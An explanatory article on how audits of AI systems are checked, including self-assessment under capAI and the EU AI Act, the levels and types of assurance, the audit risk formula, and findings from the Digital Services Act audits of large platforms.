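# How AI Audits Are Verified: Checks on Third-Party and Self-Conducted Audits

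## What an AI audit is and what it means to check one

In an AI audit, an auditor gathers evidence about an AI system or the company behind it, judges whether it meets stated criteria, and reports the result to people who will rely on it. These may be customers, regulators, judges, investors, or people the system helps make decisions about, such as job applicants and patients. Few of them see the evidence. Most get only a report, often just a summary of one, and must decide how much to trust it.

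Companies audit themselves, sometimes with a published procedure such as capAI, the self-assessment method of Floridi and colleagues (2022). They also hire outsiders, and some governments have begun to require audits. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has undergone a bias audit within the past year. Information about the audit must be public and candidates must receive notice, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would require developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year if their revenue exceeds $500 million. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a related California bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer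 Protection, describes the Illinois bill's terms.

Checking an audit means asking whether a reader is right to rely on its conclusion. Several parts of an audit can fail independently, so it helps to separate them first.

### The parts of an audit

A software vendor might sell a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The vendor promises that the tool recommends men and women at similar rates. A supermarket chain that wants to buy the tool asks for an audit.

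The vendor is the auditee, the company whose system the auditor examines. Its promise about men and women is the audit criterion, though a criterion can also be a law or a technical standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary of the field, calls for the criteria to be fixed before the audit begins. Otherwise, an auditor could look at the results and nearly always find a criterion that the system meets.

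Audit evidence is the basis for the audit's conclusion. It includes the tool's logs, test results, design documents, and interviews with the vendor's engineers. Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), evidence must be relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion to reach findings, then weighs the findings together to reach a conclusion.

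The supermarket chain is the relying reader, or what accountants call the "intended user". ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, recognises an engagement as assurance only if at least one intended user is someone other than the party responsible for the information. Under this rule, a vendor that runs the same tests only to guide its own engineers is not providing assurance, however much it may learn from them.

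People in AI use the word "audit" loosely. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, complains that auditing, evaluation, red-teaming and assurance are often used as synonyms, and *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) tries to sort them by purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, draws a clearer distinction. It uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or its developer. Counting how often the hiring tool recommends women is an evaluation. That evaluation becomes part of an audit when a qualified person compares the count with the vendor's promise and takes responsibility for a conclusion that others will use.

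*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems built from several components, found that most of the audits resembled evaluations. Over half of the documents named no explicit auditor role, and most of the actors were neither external nor independent. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these findings apply more to research than to commercial auditing.

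In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, certification is a third party's statement that requirements have been shown to be met, so an audit that finds they are not met does not lead to a certificate. When a vendor issues such a statement about its own tool, it is called a "declaration". Accreditation applies to the auditing organisation and attests that it is competent and impartial.

### First, second and third parties

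Standards bodies classify audits by the auditor's relation to what is being audited. In a first-party audit, also called an internal or self-conducted audit, the vendor examines its own tool. In a second-party audit, the supermarket chain, as the prospective user, examines the tool or sends someone to do it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) identifies government purchasing of AI products as a likely setting for second-party audits. In a third-party audit, the auditor neither supplies the tool nor has any interest in using it.

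Sources differ on how to classify an auditor whom the auditee pays. ISO/IEC counts a consultant as first party if the consultant acts for the vendor and under its control. An auditor whom the vendor pays but does not control can be a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls any auditor hired by the auditee "external" and reserves "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits whom the auditee has not hired. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) accepts either arrangement as independent, provided that strict safeguards against conflicts of interest apply when the auditee pays. The classification of regulators also varies. ISO's auditing guidelines list government agencies among third-party auditors, while the ISO/IEC vocabulary gives regulators who protect consumers as an example of second parties.

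The ISO/IEC sense of "third-party" is more useful for AI because it separates who performs the audit from who pays for it. But used this way, the label gives readers little information, since a third-party auditor may have had full access to the vendor's servers or may have seen only a slide deck. Bogen more usefully asks whether the developer controls which systems the auditor examines, what the auditor may ask, and how much of the result is made public.

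### Done, correct, acceptable

Suppose the report on the hiring tool states that the auditor tested version 4 on last year's applications and found similar recommendation rates for men and women. A reader who concludes from this that the tool is fair has accepted three claims at once: that the auditor did the work described, that the conclusion is true, and that the tool is acceptable to use.

Whether the auditor did the work is a question about past events, such as whether anyone ran version 4 and on which applications. Dated logs and working papers can settle it if the report is detailed enough to compare with them. The Illinois bill would require some of that detail. An auditor's report would have to list the people involved, describe the method and the information reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

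None of this guarantees that the conclusion is true. An auditor can carry out every step faithfully and still be wrong about the tool, and an auditor who skipped the tests may, by luck, have passed a tool that does treat men and women alike.

Whether an audited system is acceptable depends on the audit's criteria and on what the reader thinks of them. The words "independently audited" on a careers page don't tell a reader what the audit found. According to DCWP's guidance, Local Law 144 requires a bias audit but no particular action on the results. An employer can therefore publish an audit showing a wide gap between groups and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

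People can also agree on the facts but disagree about whether they are acceptable. The Californian committee gives the example of American Airlines, which extended its booking program to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. When Congress investigated, the airline's president did not deny this and said the preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system.

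### How an audit goes wrong

An auditor can reason well from bad evidence and still reach a false conclusion about a tool. For example, the vendor might hand over last year's logs but leave out a region where the tool recommended few women, either deliberately or because of a logging fault. ISO expects auditors to work from samples, since their time and resources are finite, but even a careful sample will miss whatever the records leave out. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels and judge the top two not yet feasible. Only the highest level would let an auditor rule out material deception by the auditee.

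An auditor can draw the wrong inference even from complete and honest records. For example, the auditor might pool all vacancies, so that a surplus of women among the recommended cashiers hides a shortage among the recommended managers. Or the auditor might drop every applicant who left the question about sex blank, without checking how those applicants fared. If the report gives only the final rates, readers may not be able to detect either choice.

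Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, demonstrated the problem on their own work. They examined a common technique for testing benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. In this technique, the auditor alters a benchmark slightly and checks whether the scores still measure what they should. Using five safety benchmarks and two openly available models, they showed five kinds of fault in the analysis that could produce a spurious conclusion and would not be visible in the reported numbers. When they put their own results through six due-diligence checks, none came out as confirmatory. The case study is small, and they present the list of faults as a start, but it shows that an honest auditor with real data can publish a finding that is an artefact of the analysis.

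The remaining kind of error occurs when the audit's criteria or scope are too narrow for how someone uses the report. For example, the auditor might compare only men with women, while the supermarket chain treats the report as clearance on age and disability too. Or the auditor might test only applications for shop work, while the chain uses the tool to pick managers.

Audit criteria can also miss the property that matters most. When New York City drafted its rules for Local Law 144, one commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the bias audit relied solely on impact ratios, which compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. These ratios don't measure validity, which here means whether the tool's scores reflect fitness for the job. The objection is a good one, because a tool that recommended applicants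 by coin toss would show almost no gap between groups, even though its choices had nothing to do with fitness.

Forensic laboratories in the United States use software to estimate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect, and each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for those tests. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treated the tests as audits and compared five published reports with the standard. All five could pass as compliant but fell short of the standard's purpose. The laboratories mainly measured narrow software performance, although the standard was meant to cover the wider system, in which analysts choose some of the inputs. They did not limit the software's use in light of the errors they observed, and they omitted details that an outsider would need to verify their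 claims. Jin and colleagues trace much of this to undefined terms in the standard and to verbs such as "address" and "consider", which a laboratory can satisfy with little or no testing.

Here, the people relying on such audits are judges, who have interpreted them differently. One court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results. Others excluded results because the DNA sample in the case lay outside the range the laboratory had validated. Readers can catch this error as those courts did, by comparing the scope of the audit with the use in question.

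Either bad evidence or bad inference can produce a false clean report, which finds compliance despite a material failure. A report based on narrow criteria can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true.

### What AI auditing took from accountants

Much of this vocabulary comes from financial auditing, as does the three-party arrangement of auditor, responsible party and intended user. In APESB's Australian *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), the practitioner gathers evidence to raise the intended users' confidence in information that someone has measured against criteria. An AI audit fits that description fairly well. Some writers also want AI auditing to adopt institutions like those of financial auditing. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, draw on financial auditing to argue for government-mandated audits by professional auditors, and Brundage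 and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

Financial accounts cover a period that has ended, but an AI system can change after its audit. The vendor can update its hiring tool the week after the auditor leaves, and the people applying will change too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors attach explicit conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses when those conditions no longer hold.

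Accountants also have settled standards to audit against. In its July 2026 analysis, the Californian committee noted numerous failed attempts to require independent AI audits in the state, and blamed the lack of a robust framework for who may audit and by what standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Even where people agree on what to look for, measuring it is hard. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends.

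Checking an AI system's behaviour is less clear-cut than checking whether an invoice matches a delivery, because the behaviour is statistical. A hiring tool built on a language model may score the same application differently on two runs, and auditors can only estimate how often it recommends women from the applications they tested. Two competent auditors can therefore report different figures without either making a mistake. Anyone who repeats an audit has to decide beforehand how large a difference would count against the original.

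### Why the auditor's own account is not enough

A supermarket chain that doubts the report on the hiring tool can ask the auditor for the working papers. These may reveal errors in reasoning, such as pooling the vacancies, and should show what the auditor left untested. They will not reveal the region missing from the vendor's logs, because the auditor never had that data, and an auditor who invented a test can also invent the paperwork. To catch either problem, the chain needs evidence that the auditor did not produce, such as its own record of who applied and whom the tool recommended, complaints from applicants, testimony from a vendor employee, or a fresh run of the tool by someone else. Agencies that oversee audits need outside checks for the same reason. An audit completed by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", partly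 because its compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper.

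## Audits that companies conduct on themselves

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells a high-risk AI system. The "provider", the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, is responsible for this assessment. For most high-risk systems, including tools that screen job applicants, the company that built the system will be the only auditor.

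*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) set out a step-by-step procedure for such an assessment while the Act was still a proposal. The European Commission's 2021 draft required companies to assess themselves but did not specify how. The procedure takes the form of three documents: a long protocol for internal use, a datasheet for a public register and a scorecard for customers.

### The internal review protocol

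The protocol is a checklist of 40 items that staff complete in order, from the first design of a system to its retirement. Each item specifies a statement to confirm, the supporting information to supply, and who must answer: the top manager responsible for AI, the product owner, the project manager or the data scientist.

The design stage has nine items. At the hiring-tool vendor, the top manager would confirm that the company has defined its values, published them and put someone in charge of upholding them. The project manager would write down what the tool is for and what counts as good performance. Setting these criteria early matters because, as Floridi and colleagues note, pressure to finish a project can tempt people to rationalise a system's performance afterwards.

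Development has eleven items. The project manager lists the training data, checks that they are representative, accurate and complete, and records the risks of the chosen model. The data scientist records how the model performs on the training data. Evaluation has eleven more items. The data scientist tests the tool on data not used in training, examines its performance on protected attributes such as sex, and looks for patterns of failure. The product owner then documents the launch and confirms that the tool still meets its criteria in real use.

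Seven items cover the tool's operation. The product owner describes how changes in the data could degrade the tool, plans how to monitor it, and sets up a complaints process. The last two cover its retirement, including what happens to the stored records.

The project manager answers 15 of the 40 items, the product owner 12, the top manager seven and the data scientist six. For each item, Floridi and colleagues chose the person "best placed to ensure and confirm" that the company meets the requirement, so the person who does the work often also confirms that it was done. This is sensible in a checklist meant to stop people forgetting things, and the procedure is aimed at two such failures, leaving out a critical task and doing one incompletely. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *A report from the Universities of Oxford and Bologna will help protect society from unethical AI*, co-author Mariarosaria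 Taddeo described the aim as finding points of failure, fixing them promptly and learning from them.

The protocol is weaker as evidence for an outsider. Fifteen items require only a short description, including item 23, on protected attributes, whose wording the data scientist could satisfy with a sentence or two. The stricter item 22 requires test results in statistical terms, but no item requires the company to attach the underlying data or have a second person repeat a test.

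### What outsiders receive

The protocol is a restricted document. Floridi and colleagues compare it to accounting data, which a company may disclose to support a contract or answer a legal challenge. A large supermarket chain could make disclosure a condition of purchase, but a rejected applicant would probably have to go to court to see the protocol.

The summary datasheet goes into a public EU database and has twelve entries, including the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, the countries where it is on sale, and a copy of the provider's declaration that the system conforms to the Act. None of the entries are test results, although the instructions for use, which the provider also files, might contain some.

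The external scorecard summarises the finished protocol under four headings: purpose, values, data and governance. The published example, for an invented shopping recommender, lists the company's values as fairness, transparency and inclusion, discloses that the system uses gender and age, and names a manager who handles complaints. It does not show whether the system treats men and women differently. Floridi and colleagues suggest adding a numerical risk score, but their chapter on the scorecard gives no formula for one.

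They are also inconsistent about whether a company must show the scorecard to outsiders. The executive summary first calls its release optional, then describes it as a public document that "should be made available to all counterparties concerned". A later chapter again calls release voluntary. The difference matters because the scorecard is the only one of the three documents written for customers, and a company with something to hide can treat its release as optional.

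| Document | Who fills it in | Who sees it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review protocol | Four members of the company's staff | Staff, and a customer or court if the company discloses it | Reported results against the raw test data, given access to both |
| Summary datasheet | The provider or its representative | Users of the EU database | Whether a declaration exists and whether the stated purpose matches actual use |
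| External scorecard | The provider, from the finished protocol | Whoever the company chooses, on the optional reading | Contact details, review dates, and whether the application form collects data the scorecard leaves out |

### Independence and the "remaining gap"

Floridi and colleagues hold that an auditor must be independent of the auditee. They accept a specially designated unit inside a large company as the auditor, provided it works separately from day-to-day management, because separation from the chain of command reduces the risk of collusion. But their protocol, capAI, assigns no tasks to such a unit, and all four respondents manage, build or run the system. They nevertheless describe the assessment as "independent" in the abstract. A company would achieve that independence only by adding something capAI does not require, such as an internal audit team that repeats some of the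 tests.

The section of capAI entitled "The remaining gap" describes a lack of instructions. The draft Act did not specify how to carry out an assessment, so companies needed guidance on verifying claims about their own systems. Thelisson and Verma make the same complaint about a later draft in *Conformity assessment under the EU AI act general approach* (2024). A supermarket chain worries instead about whether anyone but the vendor has looked at the tool, and better instructions for the vendor do not address that.

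In their discussion of limitations, Floridi and colleagues warn of "ethics bluewashing", or unsubstantiated claims about how ethical a company or system is. They argue that auditing can reduce it when the auditor is independent and the results are public. A vendor that completes the protocol itself and keeps the scorecard private meets neither condition.

They also warn that a company may withhold information from its auditor or temporarily change a system's behaviour, and that such "management fraud" can still go unnoticed. They assume that the company has to deceive an auditor. In a self-conducted audit, a dishonest manager may only need to write a false entry. Their remedy for lenient auditors is to revoke the licences of both the auditor and the system owner when a system fails. This does not help with self-conducted audits either, since a company needs no licence to assess itself.

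### Self-assessment in the final Act

According to its online record, capAI was last revised in July 2022, two years before the Act came into force. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's national accreditation body, lists it among the studies that rely on earlier drafts. Companies can find guidance on the final text in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025).

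According to capAI's chapter on the draft Act, the provider of a stand-alone high-risk system would need an outside assessor, called a "notified body", wherever harmonised standards did not yet exist. These are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet a law's requirements. In the final Act, that rule covers only biometric systems, such as face recognition, as the European Commission's *Article 43* shows. Providers in the Act's seven other high-risk areas, which include education, employment and law enforcement, assess their own systems whether or not standards exist. The Act calls this "internal control". AI inside products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, some of which require an outside assessor.

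The Act's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* consists of three checks that the provider carries out itself. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the procedures it uses to design and test its products, complies with the Act. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It also verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation.

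For these tasks, the provider compares its own documents with the law and with its own practice, but does not test the system again. The audit therefore relies on those documents to report test results accurately. Under the outside procedure, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

Floridi and colleagues write that capAI satisfies all the requirements for internal control, but this seems overstated. None of its 40 items involves checking the quality management system against the Act, which is the first task in Annex VI. A vendor using capAI would still need to do that check separately.

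The technical documentation has to show that the system complies and give authorities enough information to assess this themselves. Once the provider is satisfied that the system complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and registers the system in the EU database. Annex VI does not require the provider to send the documentation to anyone.

A provider can even decide that its system does not need to be assessed. Jacobs and colleagues explain that a system in a listed area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement, documents it and registers the system, and authorities may ask to see the reasoning. A tool that recommends whom to interview should not qualify for this exemption, since it influences the decision, but the provider is the first to judge whether it qualifies.

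### When the duty begins

Providers originally had to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, the delay was due to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The regulation postponed the requirements that a provider would assess its system against, though not Article 43 itself. As of December 2026, therefore, no hiring-tool vendor has to carry out the assessment for which Floridi and colleagues wrote their procedure yet.

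Some systems will never have to be assessed, because the requirements do not apply to a system already on the market on the starting date unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a system's type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards without an assessment. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. That end date does not protect a private supermarket chain, which should check when the tool first went on sale before relying on the Act.

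### Inspection after sale

The Act relies on market surveillance authorities, the public agencies that check products already on sale, to catch what self-assessment misses. Article 74 gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. They can also demand source code if they need it to assess conformity and other means of checking have proved insufficient. They can therefore see much more than a customer can under capAI. With the testing data and access to the tool, an inspector could rerun the test behind any entry in the protocol.

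The European Union's 2026 amendments make the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, the inspector for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into the largest online platforms. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A national authority would normally oversee a vendor that builds its hiring tool on another company's model.

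Other public bodies can start an inquiry. An equality body looking into discrimination can request a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider where necessary. The AI Office may act on its own initiative or on a complaint. But the law does not require an inspector to read every self-assessment, so someone still has to suspect a problem before an inquiry begins.

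### The case for self-assessment

The argument for letting companies audit themselves is that developers know their systems best, outside auditors are scarce, and the law punishes companies that make false declarations.

Developers know most about how a system works. The data scientist at the hiring-tool vendor knows which records the team discarded and which tests it ran twice, and an outsider might take weeks to find out. But the vendor knows less about how the tool behaves once customers have it. Floridi and colleagues point out that users may use a system in ways its developers did not foresee, and that a customer may control the logs. Developers also may not disclose what they know. Floridi and colleagues observe that companies in other self-regulating industries have used their inside knowledge to obtain weaker standards. Developers' knowledge is therefore a good reason to have them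 gather the evidence, but not to stop anyone else from examining it.

Auditors are in short supply. Floridi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the auditing ecosystem the Act would need did not yet exist, and four years later the EU was still citing delays in setting up its conformity assessment system. The law also helps keep the supply low, because few firms will train staff to assess hiring tools for the EU if no vendor has to use an outside auditor. The 2026 amendments list the categories for which a notified body can apply, and biometrics is the only one of the eight listed high-risk areas with its own category.

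Article 43 of the Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and how much capacity notified bodies have. To judge how well internal control works, the Commission would need to know how often self-assessments are wrong, which it can learn only if someone re-examines a sample of them. Even if there are too few auditors to check every system, they could still check one in fifty.

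The premise about punishment matters most, because punishment is supposed to make up for the lack of an outside auditor. The draft Act that Floridi and colleagues summarise set fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities false information. The final Act lowered this to €7.5 million or 1%, and set a maximum of €15 million or 3% for breaches of a provider's main duties. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two figures. Since the 2026 amendments, it has been the lower figure for "small mid-caps" (companies just above the EU's size limit for small and medium-sized businesses), as it already was for smaller firms.

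A small mid-cap vendor with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million for breaching its main duties. If repairing a biased tool would cost €300,000, fines alone would justify the repair only if the vendor thinks it has more than a one in ten chance of being caught and fined the maximum. Lawsuits and lost customers would lower that threshold, but they also depend on someone finding the fault. Fines also don't prevent honest mistakes by a data scientist who believes the entry is true.

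The fine for false information is also limited to information that a company gives in reply to a request from an authority or a notified body. It does not cover a false entry in an internal protocol while the protocol stays in the company's files.

The better argument for procedures like capAI is that they leave a record. An inspector who finds a biased tool can compare the recorded entry with the data and question the person who wrote it, instead of having to reconstruct who tested what. This makes a later audit cheaper, but that only helps if one takes place.

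### Following one false entry

Suppose the vendor tests its hiring tool on 10,000 past applications, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of five regions. In four regions the tool recommends 20% of the men and 19% of the women. In the fifth, it recommends 20% of the men but only 9% of the women. The data scientist leaves out the fifth region and writes under item 23 that the tool recommends men and women at nearly equal rates, 20% and 19%.

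The project manager has the earliest chance to notice the discrepancy. Under item 26, the project manager confirms that the tool meets its performance criteria, using results that the same data scientist documented. If those results give the number of applications tested as 8,000, anyone who knows that the test set held 10,000 could quickly spot the difference, but capAI does not require anyone to compare the two numbers.

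If the project manager misses it, the Annex VI review probably will too, because the technical documentation repeats the figures from the protocol and the documents therefore agree. The vendor then signs the declaration and registers the tool. Neither the datasheet nor the scorecard includes recommendation rates, so the public has no rates to question.

After the sale, the supermarket chain is best placed to find the error. If it hires in the fifth region and 200 men and 200 women apply, it can expect the tool to recommend about 40 men and 18 women, a gap too wide to attribute to chance. The gap could take a few months to appear. To find it, the chain has to record applicants' sex and count the recommendations by region, and it needs some reason to do both. The vendor's product owner is supposed to confirm that the tool performs well in real use but may never see the chain's records, and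 a rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection.

A complaint could lead a market surveillance authority to investigate, perhaps years after launch. The AI Office, where it is the responsible body, has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. An inspector who asks for the test data and receives all 10,000 applications can repeat the calculation and find the missing region within a day. If the vendor hands over only the 8,000, it also risks a fine for giving false information in reply to a request. But the figures in the protocol will match the file, so the inspector will need the chain's own hiring records to discover that a region is missing.

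## How much confidence an audit report claims

If the supermarket chain does not trust the vendor's own claims about the hiring tool, the vendor may hire an outside auditor. No auditor can promise to find every fault, so the chain needs to know how confident the auditor is in the conclusion. Accountants have standard wording for stating this confidence.

### Levels of assurance and types of opinion

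Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as "the tool recommends men and women at similar rates". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly interviews and comparisons of figures, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. A hurried reader may take either conclusion as a pass, but an auditor who checks less can more easily state the limited conclusion truthfully, because they are less likely to find problems.

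Neither level of assurance is a guarantee. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of the largest online platforms, defines reasonable assurance as "high but not absolute", without giving a number. The consultancy FTI Consulting audited the social network X under those rules. Its report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), defines the term more loosely, and also without a number, as comfort short of a guarantee but adequate "given the likely benefits achieved".

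The auditor also chooses a type of opinion. A clean opinion means the auditor found no material failure. A qualified opinion is clean except for a stated problem, which may be a contained failure or a gap in the evidence. An adverse opinion means the failures are so widespread that the subject as a whole does not meet the criteria. A disclaimer of opinion means the auditor could not get enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

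The hiring tool would earn a qualified opinion if it treated men and women alike in every region but one, and an adverse opinion if it favoured men in most of them. If the vendor could not produce the data needed to calculate the rates, the auditor should disclaim an opinion. The chain should not read a disclaimer as a mild pass or a mild fail, because the tool could be perfectly fair or badly biased.

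### The audit risk formula

Accounting textbooks break the chance of a false clean report into three factors:

**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Inherent risk is the probability that the tool has a material failure before anyone checks it. Control risk is the probability that the vendor's own checks do not catch and correct that failure. Detection risk is the probability that the auditor misses a failure that got past the vendor.

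Suppose these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Multiplying them gives 0.05, or 5%. Among 1,000 similar tools, 500 would start with a material failure. The vendors would catch and repair 300 of these, leaving 200. The auditors would find 150 and miss 50, which is 5% of the 1,000.

This 5% is the joint probability that a tool has a material failure and passes its audit. The supermarket chain already has a clean report and wants to know how likely that report is to be wrong. If auditors never raise false alarms, all 800 sound tools pass, along with the 50 faulty ones that auditors miss. The chance of a material failure given a clean report is therefore 50 out of 850, or about 6%.

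With a detection risk of 0.5, the auditors would miss 100 faulty tools, and the chain's risk would rise to 100 out of 900, or about 11%. With a detection risk of 1, all 1,000 tools would pass and the risk would be 20%, the same as without an audit. False alarms also raise the risk, though less. If the auditors in the original example wrongly failed a tenth of the sound tools, 50 of the 770 clean reports (6.5%) would be false.

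In practice, auditors choose an acceptable audit risk, assess the inherent and control risks, and then use the formula to work out how thorough their own tests must be. If a vendor has no working checks, control risk is 1, and the auditor would have to lower detection risk from 0.25 to 0.1 to keep audit risk at 5%.

The multiplication is valid only if detection risk refers to failures the vendor has already missed, which tend to be harder to catch. If the auditor works from the same file of 8,000 applications as the data scientist who left out the fifth region, both will calculate rates of 20% and 19%. An auditor who catches three-quarters of failures in general may have no chance of catching this omission.

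### Why the inputs are missing for AI

Nobody has yet measured these three risks for AI systems. To estimate inherent risk, researchers would need to agree on what counts as a material failure, then examine many comparable systems thoroughly enough to know which ones had such failures. To estimate control risk, they would need to know what share of failures companies catch, but companies cannot count the failures they miss. To estimate detection risk, they would need to plant known faults or repeat finished audits, then count what the original auditors missed. Even good estimates could go out of date quickly, since a failure rate for last year's hiring tools may not hold for tools built on a newer model.

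Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of the quality of audits, which could supply some of the missing data. Until those data exist, auditors must use judgement to rate the risks, and any percentage they put on a conclusion would look more precise than it is.

The formula is still useful for showing what a track record can prove. If only 2% of tools have a fault when the auditor arrives, an auditor who passes every tool without looking will be right 98% of the time. Buyers should therefore ask how many faults an auditor has found, and in what sort of systems, rather than how few of its clean reports turned out to be wrong.

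### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires audits that give reasonable assurance. The largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must commission and pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors largely examine AI, including the recommender systems that choose what users see. The European Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and its extra duties start at the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Under the audit rules, ChatGPT's first audit report should be complete by about the end of 2027.

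The European Commission's regulation requires reasonable assurance on every obligation. Before starting, the auditor must analyse the inherent, control and detection risks for each obligation, though the regulation gives no formula for combining them. It defines audit risk as the risk of any incorrect conclusion, so the term covers wrongly finding a breach as well as wrongly finding compliance.

Under the rules, the auditor bases the audit criteria on benchmarks that the company provides and uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor must test the company's internal controls, but has to test the algorithms only when there are reasonable doubts or when the auditor thinks it necessary. An auditor with few doubts can therefore reach reasonable assurance about a recommender system mainly by analysing documents, logs and procedures.

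The DSA also bars an auditor from selling the company related consulting services in the year before or after the audit, from auditing it for more than ten years in a row, and from charging a fee that depends on the result. The company itself must check that the auditor qualifies. The consultancy ban applies to the whole auditing organisation, but in its declaration for the X audit, FTI vouched only for the staff it had assigned, stating that they had not worked on X matters for at least 12 months.

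EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 first-round audits, which the audited companies published in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) lists EY as the auditor of Google Search, Deloitte of Booking.com and KPMG of AliExpress. Every service except Wikipedia received a negative opinion. In the second round, a year later, 19 services received negative opinions, the video-chat site Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat's was "positive with comments". Temu and XNXX had not yet published their reports, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

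The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for a second year. FTI rejected the site's argument that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe alternatives.

These results look severe because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. FTI's audit of X listed almost 80 obligations. A company with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would have about a 2% chance of meeting them all. The overall opinion therefore does little to separate careful platforms from careless ones, and readers have to go through the individual conclusions, which differ between reports. KPMG found that 43% of the second-round reports had a negative conclusion on Article 16(5), which requires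 platforms to promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what was decided and how to challenge the decision.

The DSA has no grade for a qualified opinion, but some auditors have effectively added one. The key in the audit report that Google (2025) published for its app store, Google Play, distinguishes "negative – except for", meaning partial compliance, from non-compliance. A reader who sees only "negative" cannot tell which the auditor meant.

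Confidence in the positive conclusions depends on how the auditors reached them. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that, for the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or public health, auditors had mostly checked procedures. They asked whether the platform had documented a risk assessment and matched each risk to a countermeasure. An auditor can be highly confident that such a document exists, but this does not justify the same confidence that the risk assessment in it is sound. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticised auditors for failing to set audit criteria, limited testing and reluctance to form opinions on recommender systems. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) also found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

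### When auditors decline to conclude

In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok issued disclaimers on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission was already investigating all four and might have held relevant evidence that the auditors had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised auditors to withhold an opinion in such cases. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

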